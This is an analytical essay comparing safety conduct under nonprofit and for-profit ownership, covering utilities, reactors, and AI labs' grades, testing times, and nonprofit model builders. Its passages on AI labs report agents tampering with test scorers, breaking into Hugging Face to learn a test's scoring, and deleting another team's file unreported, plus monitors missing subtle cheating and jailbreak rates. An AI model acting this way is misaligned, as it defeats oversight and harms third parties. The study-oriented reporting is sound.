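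Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money from a faulty reactor. An owner who expected to close the plant soon might also skip repairs, since there would be few future profits to protect. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that plants with more experienced inspectors do slightly better in emergency training, and that less experienced inspectors tend to get the plants farthest from the regulator's offices.

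### Why do public utilities break more rules?

Government-owned utilities have no shareholders, but they break environmental rules more often than private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) examined the compliance records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Air pollution mainly harms a plant's neighbours, while unsafe water harms the utility's customers. The table shows how much more often government-owned facilities broke the rules than similar private ones, as a share of the average violation rate.

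| Type of violation | Who is mainly at risk | Excess at government-owned facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | Neighbours | About 9% |
| Serious or persistent breach of air pollution rules | Neighbours | About 20% |
| Contaminated or badly treated water | Customers | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | Customers | 29% |

The gap in air pollution is smaller than the percentages suggest. In a typical year about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were in serious breach, and government ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other type of facility, from incinerators to factories, the difference was not statistically significant.

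They offer several reasons for the gap. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new pollution controls from its customers. The manager of a public one may have to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes, and the politicians may prefer to wait. Fines also have less effect on public utilities, because taxpayers pay them and no owner loses money. A regulator also can't credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply.

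Public agencies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, fought environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, and Congress then exempted the dam.

Regulators seem to go easier on public bodies as well. They were about 20% less likely to fine a power plant or hospital that broke air pollution rules if a government owned it. They were also slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but that difference could have been due to chance.

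A donor-funded lab differs from a government agency, partly because it can go bankrupt. Konisky and Teodoro also compare different facilities instead of following the same ones through a change of owner, and public bodies may simply have older plants or harder jobs. Their study doesn't separate nonprofit hospitals from for-profit ones either. Konisky cautioned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation was not the only possible answer, and governments could instead give public agencies more help to comply.

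But the point about fines applies to nonprofits too, because the nondistribution constraint makes money matter less to the people in charge, including the money they would lose by breaking the rules. Suppose that running a set of safety tests would save a lab $2 million in fines, net of the tests' cost, but the work is tedious and the founder would pay $1.5 million to avoid it. The founder of a for-profit would run the tests, because $2 million is more than $1.5 million. The founder of a nonprofit, who values each dollar in the budget at 50 cents, would skip them, because the savings would be worth only $1 million to that founder.

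So the nonprofit form helps most when carelessness is profitable, and it can backfire when the law already imposes heavy financial penalties for it. The reactors and public utilities both fit this pattern. Strict regulation gave the reactors' owners a financial reason to be careful, and owners who cared more about money had no worse a record. The public utilities also faced penalties, but the people in charge had less reason to avoid them.

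### How similar is AI?

AI differs from these industries in ways that affect how well their experience applies to it. The table compares the conditions that seem to matter most.

| | Can people see the harm? | Does a regulator inspect? | Do rivals race? | How much capital does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes and hospitals | Deaths, yes; poor care, often not | Yes | No, they compete for local patients | Moderate |
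| Nuclear plants | Malfunctions, yes; the risk of a meltdown, no | Yes, and it can close a plant | No | Very high, but mostly spent before the sales |
| Public utilities | Usually, through required tests | Yes, but with weaker penalties | No | High |
| Frontier AI labs | Some of it, and often late | Outside checks depend largely on the labs | Yes | Very high, and growing |

Harm from AI is harder to see than a death in a hospital. Picone and colleagues could check whether each patient was alive a year later, but nobody keeps a similar record for people whose savings a criminal stole with the help of a chatbot. Near-misses are also hard to count, as California's allegations about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggest. When customers and the public can't see the harm, a for-profit lab has less to lose by being careless, which strengthens the case for a nonprofit.

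The lack of inspection supports the same conclusion. A regulator that could stop an unsafe plant from earning money seems to have protected people near the reactors. Governments are only beginning to acquire such powers over AI, and OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If a regulator could have suspended those sales until the lab fixed its testing systems, OpenAI's shareholders would have had a strong reason to want the systems fixed sooner. The nuclear evidence is therefore a better argument for regulating AI labs strictly than for trusting for-profit labs as they are.

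Competition has very different effects on nursing homes and AI labs. A study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that private equity firms increased nursing staff at homes with many competitors and reduced it at homes with few. A home that neglects its residents may lose new ones to a competitor, whereas an AI lab that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that didn't. A nuclear reactor that closes for a month loses a month's sales, but its rivals can't use that month to make it obsolete.

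Nonprofits also have trouble growing quickly, even in industries that need much less capital than AI. Hansmann found that when demand for services such as nursing care rises fast, nonprofits expand slowly and for-profit companies fill most of the gap. He thought this was partly because nonprofits can't sell shares. Some hospitals became for-profit to raise money from investors more easily, much as OpenAI did.

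In health care, slow growth does little to undermine a careful nonprofit, because a good nursing home keeps its residents safe even if it stays small and other homes treat theirs badly. But if a careful AI lab stays small because it has no investors, the people it wanted to protect are still exposed to its larger rivals' models.

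## Do AI labs with different owners behave differently on safety?

No pure nonprofit has a model near the frontier, so nobody can compare a donor-funded frontier lab with a for-profit one. But Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures intended to restrain the profit motive, and we can check whether they behave better than ordinary companies such as Google and Meta. OpenAI also went from relying on donors to relying on investors, so we may be able to tell from its history whether it became less careful after the change.

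### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, from A (4 points) to F (0 points). The experts decided how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

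| Company | Type of owner | Overall grade | Score | Grade for governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary for-profit | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary for-profit | D- | 0.87 | D- |
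| xAI | Ordinary for-profit, formerly a benefit corporation | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary for-profit | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit | F | 0.33 | F |

The two companies with unusual structures came first and second. But Google DeepMind, an ordinary for-profit, scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.68 points above Mistral, another ordinary for-profit. Whatever makes one for-profit more careful than another seems to matter more than the difference between OpenAI's structure and Google's.

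The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. This makes little difference to the ranking. Anthropic's B for governance and Google DeepMind's C- are about 1.3 points apart, which accounts for about 0.2 of the 0.65 points between their overall scores. If we recalculate the overall scores from the published letter grades without governance, the order stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie.

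A larger problem is that the grades partly measure how much a company reveals. The institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies tell it. Only the five highest-ranked companies answered its survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and its grade fell from D to F. A secretive lab that tested its models thoroughly could still get a poor grade. The institute's evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

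The founders' beliefs may explain the top three places better than ownership does. People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI founded Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and that worry led the founders of the first two to choose an unusual structure. But such beliefs don't guarantee a high place, since Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, which is not in the top three.

### What happens when safety costs money?

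The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published Lévesque's study of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. The study compares each company's legal structure with its conduct, particularly as the companies raised more capital and prepared to sell shares. All three say they exist to benefit humanity, but their structures differ. If structure determined conduct, they would handle conflicts between that mission and profit differently.

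Lévesque found that AI labs with different ownership structures all favour financial interest when it conflicts with their missions. Lévesque attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces every lab to keep raising money. In *Coming Soon*, AI Now's summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) predicts that going public will make this worse, but will also give activist shareholders new ways to hold companies to their missions.

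The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally stop development if their models approached certain danger limits. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The four companies have very different owners but similar competitors, which suggests that competition was the main cause.

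In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three wanted their competitors to stop at the same time, under rules everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

Still, the companies do not always put money first. Anthropic lost its $200 million Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Lévesque could reply that this was a small sacrifice, since the whole contract was worth about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to a company filing that Lévesque cites. Offering Mythos only to selected partners may have cost Anthropic much more, but it also helped the company's reputation.

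The study makes a good case that none of the three structures reliably stops a company from choosing money over its mission. It is weaker evidence that the structures make no difference, because outsiders see only some of the conflicts between the two. If a lab's managers quietly delay a model by a month to fix a problem, the public may never learn there was a conflict.

### How often do their models cheat?

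Researchers can also compare how the labs' models behave. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

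| Company | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The cheating rates of the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ by only 7.2 percentage points, while rates among Google's models differ by as much as 54.8 points. Google's models all have the same owner, so ownership can't explain why one of them cheats almost eight times as often as another. Anthropic's two models in the table also differ by more than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do.

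The small gaps between the top models may not mean much. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be almost as high as the 8.0% measured for Gemini 4 Neon. The order also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

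Cheating by models is also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses an AI monitor to search for it in records of the institute's tests. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A model that cheats subtly could therefore look better than one that cheats openly.

Even a perfect count would only roughly indicate how hard a company tries. One lab may work for months on a problem nobody knows how to solve, while another gets a well-behaved model partly by luck. A cheap or old model may cheat more because it is less capable or had less training, and a company's latest model may do better because its researchers learned from the previous one. OpenAI's models topped Gray Swan's ranking less than five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to learn how a test was scored, and the company's owners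 were essentially the same throughout.

Cheating also mostly harms customers, who can switch to another company's model, so even the most profit-minded lab has a good reason to prevent it. The argument for donor funding is about harm to people who aren't customers. How well a model refuses to help with biological weapons might be a better measure of that. Gray Swan reports that attackers got past safeguards against this in 2.9% of single attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model from the company under a nonprofit, did better, but the difference could have many other causes.

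### Did OpenAI become less careful?

Comparing OpenAI at different times controls for some of the differences between companies. Journalists have reported that as OpenAI grew, it gave its staff and outside testers much less time to examine new models.

| Model | Release | OpenAI's legal form | Reported time for safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Capped-profit company | Six months |
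| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Capped-profit company | About a week for tests of the most serious risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Capped-profit company | Less than a week for some testers |

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

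The figures for GPT-4 and o3 come from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that a tester of GPT-4 had seen some dangerous capabilities emerge only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible, and the figures don't all cover the same tests, so the real decline may be smaller than it appears in the table. But automation can't fully replace two months of human testing, because people try things that nobody had thought to automate.

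OpenAI also gave less computing power to safety research than it had promised. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to getting this share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

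OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, so the exact shortfall is hard to determine. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to work for Anthropic. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team. A company can continue a closed team's work by moving the staff elsewhere, but it loses a group whose leader can argue for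 safety.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". He takes this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. The change is weak evidence of that, because the new wording closely matches the mission in the Charter OpenAI wrote in 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The reports about testing times and computing power are better evidence of what the company did.

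### Was the legal form to blame?

OpenAI had the same legal form when it released GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, so a change of form can't explain why its testing times got shorter. It also created and dissolved the Superalignment team without changing its legal form.

Competition changed much more. When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it had not yet released ChatGPT, and few people outside the field had used a chatbot of this kind. By April 2025 it was competing with Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, each of which could release a better model in any month. If OpenAI had tested o3 for six months, its competitors would have released newer models before o3 launched.

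Growth also mattered, and its effect is harder to separate from that of ownership. With more customers, OpenAI had more revenue to lose from a delay, and Microsoft, one of its investors, wanted new models for its products. Investors also gained influence before they had any new legal rights. Ebrahim describes how, in late 2024, they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company did not convert to a more ordinary for-profit. OpenAI's managers therefore had reason to please future shareholders a year before the restructuring.

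OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is too recent to show much about the effect of ownership on safety. The company's grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and the institute added two indicators between the two grades. The 2025 settlement made OpenAI's rules on safety decisions stricter on paper at the same time as the limit on investors' returns ended, so the effect of one change could hide the effect of the other.

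In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, the legal scholars Fan and Nguyen link OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a for-profit to friction on the board, the attempt to remove Altman, and the departures from the Superalignment team. They propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The public would then depend less on whether a lab's founders happened to choose a cautious structure.

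### Nonprofits that build models

Few nonprofits build notable models. A Stanford University report found that industry produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 (cited in Daly, 2026, *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*). The nonprofits Ai2, EleutherAI and LawZero are far too small to compete with the leading companies.

Ai2 is the best funded of the three. It has received money from Paul Allen and his estate, and in 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to provide another $152 million over five years. Anthropic took in that much revenue every 30 hours, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, which Yoshua Bengio expected to pay for some 18 months of research. EleutherAI began with donated computing power. When it became a formal nonprofit in 2023, its backers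 included the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

All three do useful safety work. Ai2 released WildGuard, a free tool that detects harmful requests and harmful answers. EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on making open-weight models safer by removing texts about dangerous biology from their training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training, and the filtering barely affected their performance on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information given in a prompt. This research addresses a main objection to open models, that anyone can remove their safeguards.

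LawZero wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One proposed use is to check what another company's agent is about to do and block the action if it is too likely to cause harm. In that role, LawZero would resemble the nonprofit that certifies diamonds for profit-seeking sellers.

The nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI have also made the kinds of choices that critics fault for-profit companies for. Ai2 first released Dolma, a huge collection of text for training models, under a licence with restrictions on harmful uses and a request that people report what they built with it. In April 2024 it switched to a standard licence that requires little more than credit. EleutherAI's collection, the Pile, included nearly 200,000 pirated books, and several companies trained models on it. No shareholder gained from either decision, but EleutherAI's harmed the writers whose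 books it used, a small example of a nonprofit harming strangers. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a new collection made from openly licensed and public-domain text.

The record of these nonprofits is weak evidence of how one would behave at the frontier, mainly because they have had little money to gain from being careless. In the first example, a lab stood to lose $100 million in profit by testing for three more months. If Ai2 delayed a model by three months, it would lose some attention from other researchers and perhaps some goodwill from funders. Its models are also less capable than the leading ones, so they need less testing. A lab that spent half a year looking for dangerous hacking skills in a weak model would be wasting its donors' money.

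The nonprofits that remain are also an unusual group. OpenAI was once a donor-funded lab with a few dozen staff, and it stopped relying on donors when its research began to look valuable. If other successful nonprofits would do the same, the labs that stay nonprofit will tend to be those with no chance of becoming a frontier company, or those whose leaders are unusually committed to nonprofit ownership. Neither group shows how ordinary ambitious researchers would act if they ran a nonprofit with a model worth billions.

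### How could anyone isolate the effect of ownership?

Researchers could use the hospital studies' method and compare how testing times changed at labs that restructured and at labs that didn't. But the comparison requires labs to report testing times in the same way, and they don't. OpenAI also restructured because it needed more money to compete, so it might have been under more competitive pressure than other labs at the time. Only OpenAI and xAI have changed their legal form recently, so one unusual release could decide the result. Picone and colleagues got an imprecise estimate even with more than 200 hospitals that changed owners.

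A wealthy donor could run a cleaner test on small labs. The donor would recruit 340 teams willing to work under either form of ownership, and randomly assign each to receive its money as a donation to a nonprofit or as an investment in a company. Each team would build an AI agent to sell. Just before the launch, outside testers would tell the team about a flaw that could harm strangers but not customers, and record whether the team delayed the launch to fix it.

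Because a lottery would decide which teams became companies and which became nonprofits, the founders' beliefs would be similar on average in both groups. If half of the companies and 65% of the nonprofits delayed, a trial with 340 teams would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1 million a team, the trial would cost $340 million, more than twice Ai2's five-year grant.

A larger trial could also vary how much money each team would lose by waiting. In the earlier example based on Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder would pay $30 million to avoid the guilt of an unsafe release, and valued a dollar in a nonprofit's budget at 50 cents. That founder would skip the tests at a for-profit if doing so gained the lab more than $30 million, but at a nonprofit only if it gained more than $60 million, so ownership would matter only between those amounts. If real teams behaved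 like this, the trial would find a difference only when a moderate amount of money was at stake, and a nonprofit frontier lab with billions of dollars to gain might be no more careful than its rivals.
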